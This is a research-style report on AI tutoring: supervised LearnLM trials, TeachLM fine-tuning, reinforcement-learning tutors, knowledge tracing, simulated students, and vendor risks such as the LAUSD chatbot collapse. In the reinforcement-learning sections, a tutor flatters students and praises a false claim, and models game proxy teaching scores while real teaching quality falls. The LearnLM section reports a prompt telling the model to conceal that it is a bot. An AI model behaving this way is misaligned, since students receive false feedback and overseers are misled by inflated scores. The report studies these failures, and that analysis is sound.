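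Supervisors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those where they altered only a character or two, usually an emoji. A later review of the 926 drafts they had changed found no harmful content and five factual errors, which the team reports as 0.1% of all drafts. That figure is a minimum, because the review did not cover drafts approved unchanged, which may also contain errors.

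### What the supervisors' work hides

An approval rate of 76% per message is too low for unsupervised use, because a conversation contains many messages. If a chat has ten messages and edits are independent, the chance that all ten pass with at most a tiny change is 0.764¹⁰, or about 7%. Edits probably cluster in difficult conversations, which would raise that figure, but a supervisor would still step in during most chats of that length.

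Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, accounting for 44% of edits and affecting about one draft in nine. In these drafts, LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had understood or run out of patience. Without a supervisor, some of those students would have left, as students did when Khanmigo kept answering with questions. The trial's results come from conversations in which a supervisor had already corrected this problem.

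The prompt also depended on human supervision. It told LearnLM not to reveal that it was a bot, and its sample replies to rude students included a reminder that they were speaking to a real person. This was at least partly true, since a qualified teacher approved each message and students had been told beforehand that tutors might use AI, but a developer who reused the prompt without supervisors would be lying to children.

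The trial included no chats with LearnLM alone or with an ordinary Gemini model given the same prompt. It is good evidence for a teacher and a model working together with Eedi's materials, but it does not show what the teaching data added.

### TeachLM: 100,000 hours of real tutoring

Polygence had a large archive of real tutoring sessions, which Google lacked in 2024. The archive holds more than 100,000 hours of sessions in over 150 subjects. Polygence's mentors hold or are working towards advanced degrees, and they meet each student online over four to six months to produce a research paper, podcast or other project.

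To prepare the data, software transcribed the audio and matched each remark to a speaker, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the best of several transcripts and cleaned it up. The cleaning removed interruptions such as "yeah", along with the mentors' names, backgrounds and personal anecdotes. Removing the personal details protects privacy and keeps the model from inventing a personal history, but it also removes some of the rapport-building and personal guidance, which together took up to a quarter of the first session.

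Perczel and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o on the mentors' side of the transcripts, changing only a small set of parameters. They trained a separate model on the students' side to simulate a student in tests. Each test result comes from about 100 simulated conversations.

They chose six measures and compared human mentors with ordinary models:

| Measure | Human mentors | Most ordinary models |
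|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | about 30% | 5–15% |
| Words per tutor turn | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions in each turn that asks any | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Turns before the tutor wraps up | 150–160 | 30–80 |
| Known facts about the student that the tutor draws out | 100% by definition | 40–45% |
| Checks coding skills before a coding project | nearly always | 50–80% |

Fine-tuning made the models more like the mentors on all six measures. The student's share of the words doubled, and conversations had 50% more turns. The models improved more slowly at drawing out the student's background and stayed far from the human level.

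These are improvements in style, and some are easier to achieve than they look. In Polygence's data, students' turns were about as long with GPT-4 (about 26 words, written) as with a human mentor (about 23 words, spoken). Their share of the conversation was lower with GPT-4 because its turns were so long. If a student writes 25 words and the tutor writes 200, the student's share is 25/225, or 11%. If the tutor cuts its replies to 100 words, the share rises to 20%, even though the student writes no more than before.

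Perczel and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are proxies and that a developer could pass them with a few rules in a prompt. One would also expect a model trained on transcripts with short turns to produce short turns. Apart from the simulated conversations, the only checks were informal ones by Polygence staff pretending to be students. It is still unknown whether real students learn more from TeachLM.

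### A reward for finishing the topic

TeachLM's developers plan to try reinforcement learning next. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, have already tried it in two ways, both with simulated students.

Their main system separates the choice of what to teach from the conversation itself. A language model splits a topic such as atomic structure into at most 20 subtopics and records which ones depend on which. A small program then learns, by reinforcement learning, which subtopic to work on at each turn. Its reward is:

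*R* = +10 if the student has now mastered the whole topic, and −0.1 otherwise

If the student finishes on turn 40, the total is 10 − (39 × 0.1) = 6.1. If 100 turns run out first, it is −10. (The paper's list of settings gives the penalty as 0.01, which would make wasted turns matter less.)

The simulated student follows a formula too. On the *n*th attempt at a subtopic, the chance of a good answer is *n*/*k*, where *k* is a hidden number for that subtopic. If *k* is 4, the chance rises from 25% on the first attempt to 100% on the fourth. The chance is zero if the student hasn't mastered an earlier subtopic that this one depends on.

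The system brought the student to full mastery in 78% of sessions when a seven-billion-parameter language model generated its dialogue, and in 82% when that model had also been trained for tutoring. Gemini 3 Flash, using only a prompt, reached 23%, and GPT-5-mini 3%. Choosing subtopics at random reached 28%. When the researchers revealed the hidden numbers to Gemini and GPT-5-mini, both succeeded every time, so their difficulty was working out what the student already knew. These results support keeping a separate record of progress, as AutoTutor did. They are much weaker evidence for specialised language training, since the difference between 78% and 82% could easily be chance.

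A tutor could also score well here without teaching well, because the formula for the student's progress depends on how many turns each subtopic gets, not on the explanation. A tutor that asked the same question four times would score about the same as one that explained the idea very well. The program trains without any conversation. In the tests, one language model puts the formula's result into words and another reads it back.

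### A reward for sounding like a good tutor

The second experiment did reward the conversation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and had a larger one read each conversation and give a point for each of five qualities taken from Google's arena:

*R* = manages mental load + encourages active learning + prompts reflection + stimulates curiosity + adapts to the learner

The training method compares the scores of several conversations. If four conversations score 5, 3, 3 and 1, the average is 3, so training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. If all four score 5, the comparison gives training nothing to correct, even if the conversations sound mechanical.

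The model soon began almost every turn with the same kind of praise, then repeated what the student had said. In one conversation, a student wrongly claimed that Pythagoras' theorem can find the perimeter of any triangle from two sides, and the model called this a great insight.

Tio and colleagues found 40 cases in which this model accepted or failed to correct a false statement, in about 148,000 words. SocraticLM, an earlier tutoring model, had 83 such cases in about 135,000 words. The researchers attribute these failures to rewards that favour encouragement over correction, which is plausible. But they had fewer than 1,000 words from each of the untrained models, far too few to tell whether the training had made the problem worse.

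### When the score rose and the teaching got worse

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, tested what happens when developers train a model to improve a teaching score. Their score is an index that rates lesson plans from −1 to +1. Each plan has five activities, and each activity involves five choices, such as how much support to give. The index scores every choice by how well it suits the learner described at the start, then averages the scores.

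Suppose the four levels of support score 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3 for a beginner. A plan that reduces support as the learner improves might use the first level twice, the second twice and the third once, for an average of 0.56. A plan that gives the most support in all five activities averages 0.8. The index treats the learner as a beginner throughout, so the highest score goes to a plan that assumes the learner never improves.

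The researchers fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on choices that maximised the index for the 30 cases in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored lowest. The average score for those cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42. Thirty-one trained educators, who did not know what had changed, lowered their rating from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same. In every test case, including 200 new ones, the fine-tuned model repeated the same choices in all five activities.

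The written explanations also became more generic, which probably accounts for some of the drop. Even before any training, the index had shown no relation to the educators' ratings. A developer who had first checked it against teachers' judgements would have had good reason not to train on it.

### Ordinary models with short prompts

The best recent evidence for general models comes from *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a summer 2026 study of 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 23. Some got an hour of help with the GRE, an American test for graduate-school applicants, from either a human tutor on a video call or one of 13 AI tutors in a text chat. The others watched unrelated videos. Each AI tutor was a general model with two short prompts, one for planning the lesson and one for teaching it.

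Students with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or about one and a half to two questions out of 27. They gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, with a 90% interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI and human tutoring equivalent if this interval stayed within 4.09 points either way. It fell well within that margin, though the margin is generous, at two thirds of the benefit of tutoring. The results on the verbal questions alone did not meet the criterion for equivalence.

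Six AI tutors also passed individually. The cheapest, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, cost under seven cents a session, though it only just passed and the researchers did not correct for testing several tutors. At that price, *TEAS*'s target budget of $0.34 per student per year would pay for five one-hour sessions. *TEAS* estimates that the same budget would buy less than one half-hour chat with Gemini 3 Pro.

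In a separate part of the study, 51 human tutors compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems. They liked Anthropic's models best, but some models that they ranked low still produced gains equal to those from human tutoring. This weakens the case for choosing an AI tutor by expert preference, which is also the main published evidence for LearnLM.

StudentBench does not show that teaching data is useless. Its Gemini tutors come from a family that already includes LearnLM's training, and it tested no tutor like TeachLM. It also had no group that practised GRE questions alone. Its participants were paid adults, whereas the Tennessee students often ignored their tutor, so a model with better pacing might matter more for them.

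On present evidence, a developer should start with a strong current model, a careful prompt and ordinary software to track progress. Google's team reached a similar view in 2024. It called separate fine-tuning for each product impractical because of the cost and the rapid improvement of the underlying models, and it expected prompts to remain the best tool for most developers. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a developer who needs a small, cheap model and already has good transcripts. When a new model comes out, the developer can reuse the transcripts but has to repeat the fine-tuning.

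### Who controls the tutoring records

The student and the tutor both create a tutoring conversation, but the company that runs the platform usually controls the recording. To use its recordings, Polygence relied on its terms of use and privacy policy, excluded people who had opted out, and notified everyone at the start of each recorded call. It anonymised the transcripts on its own servers, and its contracts bar outside suppliers from training their own models on the transcripts.

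This is more careful than uploading old recordings, but telling people that a call is being recorded is different from clearly asking whether the recording can be used to train an AI tutor. A mentor might agree to be recorded but object to the training, since the AI tutor could threaten her job. Polygence's programme is for high-school students, so anyone copying it would also need to find out when a parent has to agree.

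A small developer cannot easily build such an archive. At $75 an hour, the rate Northcutt and colleagues used for human tutors, 100,000 hours of tutoring would cost $7.5 million, not including transcription. Companies that already sell tutoring get the recordings as a by-product.

The free alternatives have gaps. Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025) used two of them in *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*. In MathDial, real tutors talk to students simulated by a language model. AlgebraNation's 2,318 conversations come from a forum where real students get answers from classmates as well as tutors. When Ikram and colleagues tested how well models could predict a tutor's next move, the best F1 scores were 0.49 on MathDial, which has only four types of move, and 0.27 on AlgebraNation. Experienced tutors may have several reasonable options at any point, so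 a model trained to copy the option a tutor chose is learning from a partly arbitrary choice.

The National Tutoring Observatory, run by researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Cornell, plans to release a larger collection of a million interactions between teachers and students. Northcutt and colleagues have already published anonymised data from StudentBench, which includes more than 175,000 messages between students and AI tutors. A model trained on those messages would mostly learn to imitate other models, but the data also includes test scores from before and after each session, which Polygence's measures lack. A developer could use the scores to look for the kinds of conversation that came before the largest gains, and then test those in a new trial.

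## Estimating what a student knows: where response records are still needed

Tutoring transcripts can show a model how to reply to a student. A tutoring system also needs to estimate what the student knows so it can choose the next problem, and a test-maker needs to know how hard each question is. Developers have traditionally estimated both from response records, which list who answered which question and whether the answer was right. Language models are still a poor substitute for these records, although they are becoming useful for questions that no student has answered yet.

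### Updating the estimate after each answer

Knowledge tracing estimates a student's mastery of a skill from a sequence of right and wrong answers. The classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, dates from the 1990s and assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. It uses four probabilities for each skill:

- *L*: the student already knows the skill.
- *s* (slip): a student who knows the skill answers wrongly anyway.
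- *g* (guess): a student who doesn't know the skill answers correctly anyway.
- *t* (learning): a student who doesn't know the skill learns it while working on the question.

After a correct answer, the software first updates its estimate of what the student knew, then allows for learning:

*L*′ = *L*(1 − *s*) / [*L*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *L*)*g*]

new *L* = *L*′ + (1 − *L*′)*t*

Suppose the estimated probability of mastery starts at 0.40, with a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.15. A student who answers correctly either knew the skill (0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36) or guessed (0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12). The updated estimate is 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, and the learning step raises it to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79. A second correct answer would raise it to 0.95. If the first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen to 0.08, and the learning step would have raised it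 to 0.22.

The arithmetic is easy, but it requires the four numbers, which developers normally estimate from earlier students' answers. Their values affect the result considerably; if the true guess rate were 0.40, the first correct answer would raise the mastery estimate only to 0.60 before the learning step. Newer tracing models replace the four numbers with a small neural network, which can also learn from thousands of students' records that success on one skill predicts success on another.

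### What question text adds

General text covers the mistakes people make with fractions, but not a particular student's answers. It also contains little information about how often students who miss one question go on to miss another.

In *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, Karbasi (2026) tested how much the text of the questions can help, using three sets of records from ASSISTments. The main measure is AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5.

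Karbasi gave a tracing network a numerical description of each skill, computed from the text of that skill's questions. In the main comparison, none of the versions with these descriptions beat the ordinary network on any of the three data sets. One likely reason is that skills with similar wording seldom predict each other. When Karbasi compared the links between skills that the network had learned from students' answers with the similarity of the skills' text, the highest correlation was 0.09.

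Text was more useful for deciding which questions belong together. Karbasi discarded the skill labels people had assigned, grouped the questions by similar wording, and retrained the network on the same students' answers.

| Records | AUC with people's skill labels | AUC with the best text-based groups |
|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.855 | 0.772 |
| ASSISTments 2012 | 0.737 | 0.784 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.713 | 0.740 |

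Every grouping that Karbasi tried beat the original labels on the 2012 and 2017 records, so the gains there did not depend on choosing a particular grouping. All of the groupings did worse than the original labels on the 2009 records. Karbasi suggests that the results depend on features of each data set, such as questions that involve several skills and do not fit into a single group. A developer could try regrouping with little effort, but would still need the response records for the network.

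When Karbasi cut the amount of training data, text descriptions also improved the AUC on the 2017 records in eight of nine smaller samples, by about 0.01 on average. The average gain on the other two sets was close to zero.

### Language models against trained tracing models

*Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of small tracing models with language models. Most of the researchers work at Eedi, the mathematics platform from the LearnLM trial. They trained the tracing models on 512,000 answers from 12,800 students, then used them to predict the answers of 1,600 other students. They prompted the language models with each student's earlier questions and results and asked whether the next answer would be right.

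| Model | Correct predictions | Yearly cost for 100,000 students | Time per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi's tracing model | 72.8% | under $2 | under 0.25 seconds |
| Deep Knowledge Tracing, a 2015 design | 71.8% | under $2 | under 0.25 seconds |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned on the records | 71.0% | $11,991 | 27 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompt only | 66.5% | $1,230 | 2 minutes |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 64.6% | $24,741 | 55 minutes |
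| GPT-4o-mini, prompt only | 58.6% | $2,322 | 3 seconds |

Students in the test group answered 66.5% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted a right answer would have matched Gemini's accuracy and beaten that of the other two prompted models. The prompted models' predictions were still somewhat informative. On an F1 score that gives equal weight to predicting right and wrong answers, always predicting "right" would score 0.40, while Gemini scored 0.53, GPT-4o-mini 0.58 and Eedi's model 0.67. Even the trained models were only about six percentage points more accurate than always predicting "right".

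After training on the response records, Llama 1B, a very small language model, outperformed every larger model that had only a prompt. This suggests that the records matter more than the type of model.

The tracing models were more accurate than the language models, which is a stronger argument for them than cost or speed. GPT-4o-mini costs over a thousand times as much as a tracing model, but still only about 2.3 cents per student per year. The researchers ran the open models, Llama and Qwen, on a basic server without a graphics processor, which accounts for much of the waiting time.

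All the language models in this test were small and cheap, and stronger ones might do better. Karbasi also tried OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ten students from the 2009 records and GPT-4.1-mini on ten from each of the other two sets. The two models' AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.64, compared with 0.72 to 0.86 for the trained network on the full data sets. This comparison is rough because the samples differ, and both models now have much stronger successors.

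### Whether a model adapts to the student

Predicting what a student knows is only useful if the tutor acts on the prediction. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) took 75 situations from Lynnette, a tutoring system for solving equations. For each one, they gave a language model the student's correct steps, the incorrect steps, the skills involved, the hints shown so far and the system's suggested next step, and asked what a tutor should say. They then removed one of these five items at a time and checked whether the advice changed.

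The experiment covered two versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4o, with 15 comparisons in total. The only statistically significant result was that the larger Llama model's advice changed when the student's errors were removed from the prompt. With 15 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 54% chance of at least one such result by luck alone.

But the test was so strict that it could easily miss real adaptation. Borchers and Shou compared the change in each reply with the difference between randomly paired replies, most of which concerned different situations. Removing the student's errors could considerably change the advice about 3x − 1 = 8 and still leave it closer to the original than to advice about another equation. The study therefore gives little reason to think that these models adapt well, but it doesn't show that they don't adapt at all.

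Newer evidence comes from the simulations by Tio and colleagues, in which Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini did worse than a random choice of subtopics. The failures were often partial. Students taught by GPT-5-mini mastered 77% of the subtopics on average, and those taught by Gemini mastered 84%, compared with 91% under random choice. In the second half of long sessions, Gemini increasingly jumped to the overall topic or produced choices the software could not read.

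Having a language model judge students' written replies also introduced errors. The small sequencing program succeeded in about 80% of sessions when it relied on those judgments, compared with 93% when it received the simulated right-or-wrong results directly. Exercises with checkable answers avoid that loss, which is a good reason to keep some in a conversational tutor.

### How test-makers measure difficulty

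Test-makers calibrate a question by giving it to many students. The share who answer correctly depends on who took the test as well as on the question, so they use a formula that separates the two:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the student's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. If the two are equal, the student has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

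Suppose every student in a strong class has an ability of 1, and every student in a weak class has an ability of −1. If 60% of the strong class answer question A correctly and 60% of the weak class answer question B correctly, the formula gives A a difficulty of about 0.6 and B about −1.4, despite the same pass rate. An adaptive test that treated the questions as equally hard would misjudge students.

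A trial with fewer students also gives a less precise estimate of the pass rate. If the true pass rate is 60%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points with 300 students and 17.5 with 30.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of reading, mathematics and medical questions. The rank correlation with real difficulty averaged 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models agreed with one another more than with the students' results, so asking several of them only partly solves the problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that human experts' ratings also agree only moderately with real difficulty.

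### Simulating a whole class

Simulating students is a less direct method. The developer has a model answer each question many times in different student roles, then calibrates the questions as if people had answered them. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Take Out Your Calculators* for 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from NAEP, the US government survey. Each simulated class had 300 students at four skill levels, in roughly the proportions found in NAEP.

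The simulated pass rates correlated with the real ones at 0.75 for fourth grade, 0.76 for eighth grade and 0.82 for twelfth grade. These figures come from averaging three models that had done best on the same questions, so they are probably a little too high. Averaging all ten models gave 0.72 to 0.74. When the researchers simply asked the models what share of students would answer correctly, the correlations were close to zero.

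A correlation of 0.82 sounds high, but real students provide the same information surprisingly quickly. Suppose pass rates average 55% across a set of questions, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If *n* randomly chosen students answer each question, the correlation between their pass rate and the true one is:

*r* = √[0.04 / (0.04 + 0.2075/*n*)]

The 0.04 is the variance of the true pass rates, and 0.2075/*n* is the average sampling error. With *n* = 11, *r* is 0.82. On these assumptions, a simulated class of 300 is about as informative as 11 real students. It could replace very little of a 300-student trial, but could help a test-maker decide which questions to trial. Since NAEP's trials are expensive and many new questions fail them, better selection could save a lot of money.

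The simulation was worse at predicting which wrong options students choose. The most popular wrong option among simulated students matched the most popular one among real students on only 31% to 47% of questions, compared with 20% to 25% expected by chance. This matters for a tutor like Eedi's, which uses the wrong option a student picks to diagnose a misconception.

### Why a strong model can be a bad weak student

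Language models have trouble answering like a student who hasn't learned a skill, such as subtracting fractions. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so its expert knowledge keeps shaping its answers even when a prompt tells it to act as a novice. Developers also train models to be correct and helpful, which makes it harder for them to produce convincing mistakes.

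Telling a model to answer like a weak student often has almost no effect. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5's score on mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, fell from 92.4% to 91.4% with that instruction. On the medical questions, over 90% of the models correctly answered most of the questions people found hardest. If nearly every simulated student gets a question right, the answers cannot show how hard it is.

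Language models are no better at imitating ten-year-olds. On a Norwegian reading test described in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real pupils averaged 69%, while simulated pupils had nearly perfect scores. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to that of real pupils than any leading model did, and more capable models were less realistic.

Acquaye and colleagues also found that several models that were good at mathematics were poor at imitating students:

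| Model | Own score on the questions | Correlation, grade 4 | Correlation, grade 8 | Correlation, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The weakest model here was the best imitator, but Llama was worse than the two Qwen models at both mathematics and imitation. How each company trains its models probably matters as well as the models' ability.

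Small changes to the role also affected the results. Giving the simulated students a variety of first names raised Gemma 2 9B's fourth-grade correlation from 0.62 to 0.72 in a class of 50. Acquaye and colleagues don't know why. The names may have made the answers more varied, or the answers may have reflected stereotypes about sex and race, which would be a poor basis for a school test.

These problems also affect tutors that developers train or test on simulated students. According to *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), hardly any earlier work had thoroughly checked how closely simulated students resemble real ones. A tutor that succeeds with an unusually patient and articulate simulated student may do much worse with a bored 13-year-old.

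### Better results with detailed profiles

The strongest evidence that capable models can imitate students comes from Zhou and colleagues' fractions test, in which giving each simulated student a profile of five skills greatly improved the ranking of the questions by difficulty. Among 536 students simulated by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the profiles also raised the number of different patterns of right and wrong answers from five to 133, compared with 267 among the real students. A weaker model, Qwen 3.5 27B, performed only at about the average human level even when given the profile of a student who had mastered all five skills. A model that is bad at fractions cannot simulate a student who is good at them, so choosing a weak model is not a general solution.

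The ranking of the questions was much more accurate than the estimated pass rates. The two Gemini models' pass rates were typically off by 20 to 22 percentage points when every combination of skills was equally likely in the simulated class, and by 9 or 10 points when the class copied the real students' mix of skills. A test-maker who does not yet have those students' answers could take the mix from an earlier year's results, but the estimates would be less accurate the more the students had changed.

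People also had to define the five skills and describe what mastering or lacking each one means. Simulating 100 students with Gemini 3.0 Flash then cost about $4. The test is short and has been public for decades, so the models may have seen it in training. They did not reproduce the human results without profiles, which makes recall an unlikely explanation. The method still needs a trial on unpublished questions.

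### New questions and new students

Response records cannot directly help with a question that nobody has answered, such as one a model has just generated. *SMART* (2025) describes a way to use records from older questions instead. Its developers trained a language model to prefer answers that fit a given level of ability, as judged by the calibration formula above. The resulting simulated students predicted the difficulty of unseen questions better than earlier methods, even when few questions were available for training. Zhou and colleagues report that, with a prompt alone, the match between requested and shown ability was only 0.02 to 0.04. SMART's training raised it to between 0.73 and 0.77.

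Two newer projects also start from real records. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) finds five types of student in past answers and assigns them to the model as roles. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulator on one learner's data and tests it on answers not used in training. A company with a large archive of student answers can therefore add new questions with less testing, but a new company lacks the archive this requires.

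A system may have good records for every question but none for a new student. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left out each student's first ten answers, so their comparison does not cover this case. In simulations by Tio and colleagues, a tracing method built on a language model failed in all 100 sessions. They attribute this to the method being designed for a log of past answers and a fixed set of questions.

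A language model could still read a new student's written work, or ask what she has studied, and suggest a starting value for *L*. Suppose it suggests 0.60 when a more careful assessment would have given 0.20. With the slip, guess and learning rates used earlier, two correct answers raise the 0.60 to 0.98 and the 0.20 to 0.89. A third raises the first estimate above 0.99 and the second to 0.98. A poor starting value does little lasting harm if the software keeps updating it, and the main benefit of a good one is saving the student a few questions.

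## Dependence on outside suppliers: the Los Angeles school chatbot and a withdrawn OpenAI interface

A knowledge-tracing network is a small program that a developer can run for years on an ordinary computer. But most tutors and graders built on language models get every reply from another company's servers, through an interface (API) that the company can change or close. Schools usually buy the finished product from a developer, so they depend on both the developer and the company that runs the model. In Los Angeles, the developer of a school chatbot collapsed. In August 2026, OpenAI shut down an interface that several educational products had relied on.

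### The collapse of "Ed"

Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the US, hired a Boston start-up called AllHere to build a chatbot named Ed. The contract was worth up to $6 million over five years (Education Week, 2024). Superintendent Alberto Carvalho launched Ed in March 2024 as a "personal assistant" that would answer families' questions about grades and upcoming tests in several languages.

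The district switched Ed off in June, after AllHere had furloughed most of its staff. By then the district had spent nearly $3 million, according to The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024). That was almost half of a five-year budget. Ed had been public for three months and, as Government Technology reports, had never fully launched.

AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Two months later federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They accuse her of lying to investors and spending some of the money on her wedding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud* (2024). In April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, according to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Griffin*.

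The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026, and he resigned in June. He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when he resigned, according to Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026), in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*. Carvalho has said that AllHere won the work through legally required bidding and that he had no part in choosing the company. LA School Report describes an invitation to a meeting between AllHere and district administrators five months before the vote on the contract, but could not confirm the meeting took place.

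The failure was that of the vendor, AllHere, rather than of the language model. The charges concern what Smith-Griffin told investors. The district refused to answer questions about Ed's performance, so there is little public evidence of how good its answers were. A better model would not have kept AllHere in business, and the district could not have learned about the company's finances by testing the chatbot's answers.

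The complaints about student data concern how AllHere built its software. A former AllHere engineer told the news site The 74 in 2024 that Ed put students' personal details into prompts that did not need them, and sent those details to other companies and to servers abroad. The district said it had found no link between AllHere's troubles and a separate data breach at the time, according to LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping names and records in its own database and sending the model only what it needs for the reply, which for a question about fractions would not include the child's name or attendance record.

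The experts whom Peetz Stephens and colleagues interviewed recommend vetting suppliers and trying products with a small group first. A district can learn from a small trial that a chatbot is unhelpful, but not that its maker is running out of money. To protect itself against that risk, the district needs contract terms such as payment on delivery, a copy of the code and prompts if the company fails, and the return and deletion of student data.

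In September 2026, the Los Angeles district blocked all generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). Two months later, Google announced that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI. The district was still reviewing the announcement when Yu (2026) wrote *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* Blodgett and Madaio had objected that schools get a say only after suppliers have made the important decisions, and Google's decision affected a search engine that schools had used for years.

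### What OpenAI switched off

OpenAI introduced the Assistants API in late 2023. It stored a developer's instructions, uploaded documents and users' conversations on OpenAI's servers, so a small team could build a tutor by writing little more than a chat window. OpenAI gave a year's formal notice before closing the interface on 26 August 2026 (Vaughan, 2026, *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave*), and all requests to it now fail.

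One product built on it was RockStartIT Tutor, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. It helps students aged 14 to 16 with an online programming course about saving bees. The team divided the course text into labelled parts, such as hints, explanations, common misconceptions and solutions that the tutor must not reveal. GPT-4o searched these parts and was supposed to give a hint first. Thirteen people, mostly university students and trainee teachers, tried the tutor and rated it 4.6 out of 5 for ease of use.

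Happe, Fuchß and colleagues (2025) published the design in *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* in December, more than three months after OpenAI's notice. They called it highly replicable, but a copy made that month would stop working about eight months later. The table shows what a team with this design would have to rebuild.

| Part of the tutor | Before the shutdown | Work needed to move it |
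|---|---|---|
| Labelled course text | Files uploaded to OpenAI's search tool | Connect the same files to a new search tool |
| Teaching instructions | Stored in an "assistant" | Copy them into the team's own code |
| Memory of each conversation | Stored in a "thread" | Save messages in a database or in OpenAI's newer Conversations API |
| Requests for replies | A "run" that the software checked until it finished | Rewrite the code for OpenAI's Responses API |

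The hand-written course material is the easiest part to save, because it is in plain text files that work with any supplier's model. Most of the rebuilding involves services that had saved the team work.

Developers could lose old conversations more easily. OpenAI had said early on that they would be able to preserve all their data, according to the forum thread *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?* They could do so only until the API shut down. The command that retrieved old threads no longer works, so OpenAI now tells developers in its *Assistants migration guide* to use messages they have already stored.

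The same guide describes how to turn each assistant into a stored "prompt object" on OpenAI's website. It also warns that OpenAI is withdrawing prompt objects, which were due to close on 30 November 2026. A developer who followed the instructions but missed the warning would have had to move the same text twice within a few months.

The shutdown also affected Moodle, a free platform that many schools and universities use for online courses. According to Moodle's *OpenAI Chat Block*, 2,602 sites in January 2026 had a chat plug-in that could run on either the Assistants API or a simpler OpenAI interface. Teachers could pick an assistant for each course and change its instructions. By February the maintainer, Bryce Yoder, had rebuilt the plug-in to use Moodle's own AI system, which can connect to several suppliers. The new settings described in Moodle's *AI Chat Block* let teachers write instructions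 and background information, but not select an existing assistant.

Other developers kept building on the old interface. Moodle's *OpenAI ChatBot* (2025), a different plug-in for course tutoring, came out on 7 October 2025, six weeks after OpenAI announced the closing date.

### Retired models and silent changes

When a supplier withdraws an interface, software that relies on it stops working at once, but the model behind it may still be available. GPT-4o remained available after OpenAI withdrew the Assistants API, so a developer could rebuild the connection and keep the same model. When a supplier retires the model itself, the developer can often switch to a new one by changing a single line of code, but nobody yet knows whether the software will teach or mark in the same way.

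Many of the systems tested in recent studies are about to face this problem. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Heickal and Lan's programming hints came from GPT-4o mini, and the University of Maryland's tutor used GPT-4o. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave three months' notice for the models retiring in January, in the middle of the school year.

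When a model is withdrawn, its fine-tuned versions become unavailable too, which would include any TeachLM model running on GPT-4o through OpenAI. A developer could once repeat the training on a newer model, but OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. Anyone who depends on fine-tuning will probably need another supplier or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

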